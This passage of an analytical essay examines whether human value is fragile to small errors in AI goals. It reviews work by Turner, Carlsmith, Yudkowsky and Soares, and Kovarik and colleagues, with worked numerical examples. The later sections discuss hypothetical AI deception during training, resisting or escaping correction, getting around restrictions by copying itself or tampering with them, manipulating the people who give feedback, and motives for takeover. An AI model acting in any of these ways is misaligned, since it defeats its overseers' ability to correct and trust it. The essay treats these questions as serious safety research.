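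They also warn that taxes and other incentives don't work on malicious players. The toll doesn't change the behaviour of malicious drivers either, but it gives selfish drivers a reason to make room for them. The unsuspecting computer owners can't adjust like this because they don't know anything is wrong. Good design can sometimes help. In *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes*, Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński (2018) study a related model of network security and find that design can remove all the inefficiency from leaving defence to individuals, even when some nodes are malicious.

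Better motives don't always produce better outcomes. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied players who care partly about themselves and partly about everyone. They found that the worst-case price of anarchy rises with altruism in congestion games, where a road or other resource gets slower as more people use it, and in games where players share the cost of something they use. Altruism makes no difference in another class of games, and in some simple congestion games, where every player picks one resource from the same set, their bound falls as altruism rises. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had reported in 2010 that altruism can make outcomes in congestion games worse.

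Altruism can lead to a worse outcome than selfishness. In a hypothetical office, two departments each spend 5 hours a week struggling with an old file format. If one switches to a new format, it spends 4 hours, but the other spends 8 because it can no longer read the first one's files. If both switch, they spend 3 hours each. Selfish departments will both switch. A perfectly altruistic department may not, because moving first would raise the total from 10 hours to 12. Two altruistic departments can therefore get stuck at 10 hours, when two selfish ones would have reached 6. They could avoid this by agreeing to switch on the same day, so the lack of coordination is as much a cause as the altruism.

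*On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (2011) applies the virus game to social networks and finds that players who care about their friends never do worse overall than purely selfish ones. But a group whose members already care somewhat about their friends can do worse if they care more.

### A shared lake

Language models faced a similar problem in GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. When a greedy newcomer joined a group that had been fishing sustainably, collapse became more likely. The models tested are far weaker than today's, so the results are poor evidence of how current systems would behave.

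However, the arithmetic of the lake applies to any agents. If each takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. If one agent gets slightly greedier and takes 11, the lake starts the following months with 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and is empty by the end of the sixth month. This happens because the shortfall roughly doubles each time the fish do.

Suppose the rule is instead that each agent takes a tenth of whatever is in the lake. If one agent takes 11% and the others follow the rule, the stock shrinks by only 2% a month and is still about 78 tons after a year. With fixed catches, the others could also prevent any decline by each taking a quarter of a ton less. The greedy agent's mistake is about the same size in all three cases, but it is ruinous only if the others keep taking 10 tons as the stock falls.

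### Rules that rest on mutual need

Tolls, quotas and court rulings work only while someone is able and willing to enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs police to follow orders, and the police may refuse. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income.

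If AI takes over most of this work, that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Elections and courts might continue, but AI systems might write and interpret laws too complicated for people to deal with unaided. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from protests or officers who refuse an order.

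A small model shows how mutual need affects fragility. Suppose a ruler who spends s on schools gives the citizens a benefit of 2√s. The ruler gets a fraction a of that benefit back as tax, and cares about the benefit for its own sake with weight c. To maximise

(a + c) × 2√s − s

the ruler spends (a + c)², which gives the citizens a benefit of 2(a + c). The table compares a ruler who cares about the citizens (c = 1) with one who doesn't (c = 0).

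| Share of the benefit returned as tax | Benefit if the ruler cares | Benefit if the ruler doesn't | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (a = 1) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| A tenth (a = 0.1) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 91% |
| None (a = 0) | 2 | 0 | 100% |

If the ruler needs educated taxpayers, a completely selfish ruler still provides half as much as a caring one, but without that need a selfish ruler provides nothing. A small drop in how much the ruler cares does less harm in either case. If c, the ruler's level of care, falls from 1 to 0.9, citizens lose 5% of the benefit when the ruler needs educated taxpayers (a = 1) and 10% when the ruler doesn't (a = 0).

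In this model, citizens also lose out when the ruler's motives don't change. A caring ruler provides half as much when the schools no longer bring in any tax. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that society could drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its instructions exactly. Aligning each AI with its user wouldn't prevent this drift, because in Turner's terms the dynamics would have changed rather than anyone's motivations.

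This is a serious problem for Hanson's scenario in which humans retire comfortably. He could answer that machines that robbed people would undermine the law that protects the machines' own property. That would hold if one law covered everyone, but legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's. If people had nothing to offer and no way to resist, the machines would lose little by excluding them from the law's protection.

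Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that different institutions would keep each other in check. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies can use their profits to influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies, governments and the media all have the same incentive to replace people with cheaper and better machines, so they may all fail people at about the same time.

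People disagree about how soon any of this could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted AI progress.

### Vetoes and shared mistakes

Requiring several actors to approve a decision helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer of a harmful plan has a 10% chance of missing the harm, and any reviewer can veto the plan. The table shows how often a harmful plan gets through. In the middle column, 5% of harmful plans exploit a blind spot that every reviewer has, and each reviewer's other errors are independent.

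| Reviewers | Independent errors | Half of each reviewer's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

Each extra reviewer makes a harmful plan ten times less likely to pass if the reviewers' errors are independent, but extra reviewers soon stop helping if they all share a blind spot. A thousand copies of one AI model may provide little more protection than a single copy, since they will tend to miss the same things. Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they have the same training or employer.

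Vetoes also block good plans. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, and the errors are independent, three reviewers block 27% of them and ten block 65%. Letting the majority of three reviewers decide would block only 2.8% of good plans, but it would also let through 2.8% of harmful ones instead of 0.1%. A veto therefore makes most sense when a harmful plan would be much worse than a missed opportunity. A veto also lets any malicious reviewer block every plan. That may be tolerable when things are going well, but not when they are slowly getting worse and someone has to act, as in the lake example.

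Powerful optimisation weakens even independent vetoes. The 0.1% figure applies only when nobody has chosen the harmful plan for its ability to pass. An actor needs only one harmful plan that all three reviewers would miss, and if it could search through a million harmful plans, it would find about a thousand such plans.

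## Judging the claim apart from forecasts of AI development

A slightly wrong goal does far more damage in an unchecked maximiser than in an actor that has to get past courts, rivals and people who can correct it. Turner argued that people can still say how fragile value is without knowing what kinds of AI will be built, because fragility is a conditional claim. If the dynamics are D and the actors' motivations change by a certain amount, then the value of the outcome falls by a certain amount. This can be true even if D never comes about, just as a doctor can know that a dose of some drug would be fatal without predicting that anyone will take it.

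Turner thought that people who simply ask whether value is fragile to AI are running several questions together. He proposed asking them separately:

- With the dynamics fixed, which changes in motivation would lose a lot of value?
- With the changes in motivation fixed, which dynamics would lose unusually little?
- Which systems will people end up building if nobody does anything more to influence the result?

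Only the question of what people will build requires a forecast. Whatever happens in the AI industry, the theorems about a single maximiser show which changes in motivation can be ruinous, and the example of the toll on the congested road shows how a rule can protect an outcome from a wide range of motives.

Turner also said that Yudkowsky's original thesis is true or false whatever people do about AI. That is right, but the thesis is much stronger than any one of Turner's conditionals. It covers every future not shaped by a goal system closely based on human values, whatever dynamics produce that future. A single set of dynamics that reliably produced good futures without such a goal system would refute the thesis, but it wouldn't refute a claim about maximisers.

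### Two forecasters

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AI will have slightly wrong goals. They also agree that these goals would lose 90% of the attainable value if the AI is an unchecked maximiser, and 10% if it is part of a system that people can correct. Ana thinks the maximiser has an 80% chance of being what people build, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance. Their expected losses are

Ana: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

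Ben: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Ana and Ben agree completely about fragility and disagree only about the forecast. Even so, if someone asks them whether value is fragile, Ana will probably say yes and Ben will probably say no. News about what AI companies are building could settle their argument, but a better account of human values would not.

Their forecasts also affect what they think is worth doing. Ana estimates that making sure people build the correctable system would save 0.64 of the attainable value, but Ben estimates only 0.16.

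People can also agree on the total expected loss for different reasons. Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 50% chance of a maximiser that would lose 90% of the value, and Dev thinks there is an 80% chance of one that would lose 60%. If both accept the 10% figure for the correctable system, both expect to lose half the value. If someone then proved that a maximiser with goals like these can't lose more than 60%, Chloe's estimate would fall to 35% and Dev's wouldn't change.

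These calculations treat the error in the AI's goals as known. A full estimate would need the probability of each kind of dynamics, the probability of each error under those dynamics, and the loss from each combination, which is the only one of the three that fragility describes.

### Wentworth's alternative

Wentworth also wanted to study fragility without forecasts, but he wanted to hide the dynamics as well. He compared the idea to software that programmers can use through a simple interface without knowing how it works inside. He proposed working out once under which distance measures human values are fragile. Each scenario would then supply its own measure.

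Wentworth's approach could take much less work than Turner's. With four kinds of error and three scenarios, Turner's approach requires twelve estimates of loss, while Wentworth's might need only one study of human values and three distance measures.

But the measures may be hard to find. The error Ana and Ben have in mind loses 0.9 under one set of dynamics and 0.1 under the other, so a measure that predicts the loss has to rate the same error as large in one case and small in the other. Working that out takes roughly as much knowledge of the dynamics as calculating the losses directly. Such a measure also makes some arguments harder to follow, because two people who disagree about how far apart two goals are may really be disagreeing about what a maximiser would do, the sort of confusion Turner was trying to clear up.

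Turner's separation is better for settling arguments because it states the distance and the dynamics separately, so people can dispute either one. Wentworth's approach works better where a result holds across many scenarios. The best example is the guarantee that a maximiser loses at most 2e if its ratings are never off by more than e. People can use this guarantee without describing a world, but it still assumes something about the dynamics, because it requires the actor to be a maximiser.

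### Goals and abilities that develop together

One objection to Turner is that training shapes a system's goals and abilities at the same time. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant by rewarding it for completed sales. More training makes the assistant both more persuasive and more eager to sell. There may be no way to produce an equally persuasive assistant that is slightly less eager. If so, it is unclear what changing only its goal would mean.

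Turner can reply that nobody has to be able to build the altered assistant to analyze it, just as astronomers can work out how the Earth would move if the Sun were heavier. This is a good reply if the assistant's goal and skill are separate enough to vary one without the other in a model. If they aren't, the analyst can change the training instead, for example by rewarding large sales slightly more, and treat all the effects of that training as part of the dynamics. That comparison makes sense, but it measures how sensitive the outcome is to the training, which may be quite different from how sensitive it is to the finished assistant's goal.

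The objection is stronger against a common use of fragility in forecasts. The table gives invented losses for two kinds of AI and two sizes of error.

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimiser | 0 | 0.1 |
| Strong optimiser | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose half of all AI systems are strong optimisers and half have large errors. If strength and error are unrelated, the average loss is 0.3. If the strong optimisers have the large errors, it is 0.5, and if they have the small errors, it is 0.1. The losses in the table are the same each time, so value is equally fragile in all three cases. But a forecaster who estimated strength and error separately, then assumed they were unrelated, could greatly overestimate or underestimate the average loss.

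### Actors that change the rules

Actors can also change the dynamics. A slightly more ambitious president might abolish the elections that would have removed her. An AI might rewrite its own goal, or stop people from correcting it. If the dynamics depend on the actors' motivations, an analyst can't vary the motivations while holding the dynamics fixed.

The best reply is to change only the actors' initial motivations and let the dynamics include how goals and rules can change later. The analyst then compares two histories that start with slightly different goals and follow the same laws of change. This fits Turner's review, which describes fragility as sensitivity to changes in the initial state.

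However, the reply means that "a system people can correct" no longer describes a set of dynamics. Whether people can still correct the system in ten years may depend on what the AI wanted at the start. Suppose Ana and Ben's correctable system begins that way, but an AI with slightly wrong goals has a 25% chance of escaping correction and becoming an unchecked maximiser. The expected loss is then

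0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

instead of 0.1. If Ana believes in the 25% chance and Ben thinks the AI could never escape, they will seem to be having another argument about the future of AI. But this one is about fragility, because it concerns what slightly wrong goals would lead to from the same starting point. People who separate the questions carefully may find that they agree about fragility less than they thought.

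### Errors that are not small

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, warned Grace in a comment that a deceptive AI's real goal could be completely wrong, not just slightly wrong. He thought her optimism was mostly reasonable for an AI that had learned a proxy and wasn't deceiving anyone. He added that an honest AI could become deceptive after its release, perhaps because it cared about the long term and discovered that deception would help, or because a rival AI deliberately provoked it.

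If Hubinger is right, the effects of slight errors may not matter much, because the errors that occur will be large. This is a strong objection to relying on the claim that slight errors are harmless, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because it is a forecast about which errors will happen. It does mean that a forecast of which systems people will build has to include what those systems will want. Deception also makes it especially risky to assume that errors and dynamics are unrelated, because a deceptive AI may be both far from the intended goal and hard to correct.

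Yudkowsky has recently put more weight on large errors in an AI's goals. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains why his 2025 book with Nate Soares contains little about his old thesis. With current technology, he writes, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to learn parts of the right goal well enough for its training, but to favour something very different once it has more options.

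### Conditions that never come true

Another objection is that a claim about dynamics that never occur is useless, even if it is true. Fragility claims are about what would happen, so they are not automatically true when nobody builds the AI they describe. They differ in this way from "if P then Q" in elementary logic, which counts as true whenever P is false. For example, "If you had dropped that vase, it would have floated upward" is false, even though nobody dropped the vase.

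Claims about value fragility are useful because people partly choose how AI develops, and to choose well they need to know what they would lose under the options they reject. If a maximiser would lose 90% of the value, people have a good reason to build something else, and a warning about that loss succeeds if nobody ever builds a maximiser.

The objection is stronger against theorems about unlimited optimisation. Nobody can optimise without limit, so such a theorem is useful only if real optimisers behave similarly at the power they can reach. Often they don't, as with the Boltzmann optimiser that improves for a long time before its one mistake starts to dominate. It makes sense to use forecasts to decide which conditional claims to study, even though the forecasts don't affect which ones are true.

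### Fragility and the motive for takeover

Carlsmith distinguishes three places where an argument about AI takeover might rely on fragility. The most obvious is the judgment of how good the world would be after a superintelligent AI had taken it over. This judgment assumes the takeover, so it is a conditional claim like Turner's.

Fragility might also help explain why an AI would try to take over. Carlsmith thinks it adds little if takeover would be extremely easy and the AI had many ways to do it. A human-run world might give the AI 99% of what it could get by ruling, but it would still gain the last 1% by taking over if it was almost certain to succeed and could find a method its scruples allowed. He thinks the usual argument for expecting takeover applies even to an AI with perfect values, which might expect to run the world better than quarrelling humans could. An AI might refuse because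 it objected to any takeover, for example out of respect for fairness or pluralism, but this is different from having the right aims for the future.

Fragility matters more to an AI's motive for takeover when takeover is difficult. The worse a human-run future looks by the AI's own values, the lower the chance of success it would accept in making an attempt. Its decision also depends on how much it dislikes the steps involved and how much it fears failing.

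The separation therefore works in only one direction. The effects of slightly wrong goals under given dynamics don't depend on the forecast, but they can change it. If Ana became convinced that humans and AI systems would find each other's ideal futures worthless, she would have reason to raise her estimates of both the probability of a takeover and the loss from one. Believing that value is fragile could also make a takeover less likely, since people may then be more careful about what they build. Carlsmith suggests that they could also weaken an AI's motive for takeover by credibly committing to share power with it, which would change the forecast without making human values any less fragile.

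### Yudkowsky and Soares against Carlsmith

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AI built with anything like current methods would destroy humanity if it became superintelligent. In the paraphrase given by Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the core of the argument is that knowing a mind was produced by natural selection or training tells you little about what it will want in different conditions. It would have been very hard to predict, for example, that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want when they are far more powerful.

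The post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar point about food. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting ice cream, and wanting it frozen, rather than whatever food would help them leave descendants. The post predicts that trained minds will care, in equally odd and specific ways, about things that went along with reward in training.

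A strange goal isn't necessarily dangerous, because an AI might be easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always use more matter and energy. For example, if each preference has an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 50 preferences has a 92% chance of having at least one that is, compared with 5% for an AI with a single preference.

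Carlsmith replies that the book doesn't give a strong argument that AI systems will have so many different drives. He also points out that one open-ended preference doesn't determine what an AI will do overall, because the AI's reluctance to break rules or fear of failing could outweigh a mild wish for more galaxies. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they assume takeover would have almost no downside for the AI.

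In his main reply, he agrees with them that if an AI optimises extremely hard for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right, the world it creates will be roughly worthless to humans. He also thinks it plausible that AI motivations will remain strange. But he denies that people need to build AI they would trust to optimise the whole future. He says they could instead aim for AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI would have to reject any chance to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power, and he thinks this requirement leaves much more room for error.

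Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. If caring about honesty helps keep the first AI safe, caring about schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually faces. Carlsmith compares this to an image classifier that reliably recognises new photographs of cats, even though it can be fooled by specially designed images that wouldn't fool a person. Creating the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test of its concept. He thinks refusing dishonest actions is more like recognising cats than like creating that image.

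Carlsmith therefore asks for an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that if one set of decision rules keeps an AI corrigible, a slightly different set that produces identical behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He hasn't seen a good argument for this. His challenge has the same form as Turner's conditional, but the small change is to the rules an AI uses to reject actions instead of to its aims for the future.

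Identical behaviour in training is a weak standard of similarity, though, because an AI that pretends to be obedient until training ends would meet it. Carlsmith treats such deception as a separate problem and says he is very worried about it.

The comparison with cats also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in a thousand. An AI with no particular reason to deceive anyone will rarely choose such a plan. But if an AI is told to make as much money as possible over ten years, and deception would help, it will search among dishonest plans and may well find one that schmonesty permits. The comparison fits this second AI less well, because photographs of cats aren't chosen to fool the classifier.

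Carlsmith himself discusses this problem under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor". If you forbid an AI to lie, for example, it may find a way to take over without technically lying. He concedes that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results when told to. An AI that gives too little weight to a rule against lying will break it under pressure, and one that gives it too much will be too cautious to be useful. Part of his answer is to restrict what an AI can do, which he thinks is most realistic for systems of intermediate ability. He hopes these systems could help people make more powerful ones safe. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motivations of an AI smarter than people.

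The two sides agree about what a slightly wrong long-term goal would do under extreme optimisation. They disagree about whether rules against going rogue would survive small errors, which is a question about fragility under different dynamics. They also disagree about whether developers can avoid building the dangerous kind of AI, which is a question of forecasting. Carlsmith's hope that future systems will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 is part of his forecast. The behaviour of newer systems may strengthen or weaken that forecast, but it wouldn't change the two sides' agreement about extreme optimisation.

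### What a model would have to contain

Fragility isn't easy to measure even when it is separated from forecasts. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would need to contain to test one claim of this kind, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI optimised for it without limit. They take no position on whether the claim is true or whether such extreme optimisation is possible. This separates the claim from forecasts much as Turner recommends.

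The claim that virtually any goal would lead to extinction is slightly different from the claim that value is fragile. Suppose only one goal in a trillion is safe, but every goal close to human values is safe. Virtually any goal would then lead to extinction, but slight departures from human values would not. Value could also be fragile without extinction, since a slightly wrong goal could lead to a future that has people in it but almost nothing they value.

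Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example. Alice aims her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can't be used to test Bob's argument unless the Moon moves in it, but such a model might be useful even if it is inaccurate in other ways.

The argument they examine says that people can't specify their values perfectly, that almost anything in the world can serve as raw material for a wrong goal, that humans wouldn't survive the resulting disruption, and that a powerful enough AI could get around any restrictions. To test it, they say, a model must meet these conditions:

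- The things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic elements of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be uninformative.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way around its restrictions. It might use other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.
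- The people who made or chose the model were trying to represent the real world reasonably accurately.

For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies for the AI and show that they are nearly optimal.

Few simple models meet all of these conditions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content platform, the community's wellbeing is just one of four numbers, so we can't use the model to test whether wellbeing is hard to specify. Their theorem still shows what happens to wellbeing when a robot's goal leaves it out, but it doesn't show how often a real attempt to describe wellbeing would fail.

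Kovarik and colleagues point out that each condition makes a model more complicated. The real world meets all the conditions, but nobody can analyze it mathematically. The alternative is to experiment, but that may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger being investigated. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

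They also warn that regular correction may change the dynamics less than it seems to. If people keep training an AI on their feedback, this can amount to maximising human approval over the long term. The AI might then get more approval by manipulating the people who give the feedback than by doing what they want. If so, Ana and Ben's correctable system would be more like the maximiser than they assumed.

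Still, Kovarik and colleagues think it may be possible to split the question into independent parts that simpler models could handle. For example, one model might be used to test whether a badly specified goal gives an AI a reason to dismantle its surroundings, and another to test whether it could get around a particular restriction. Neither model would require a forecast of when anyone will build such an AI, but someone would still have to show that the two results hold when both problems occur together.
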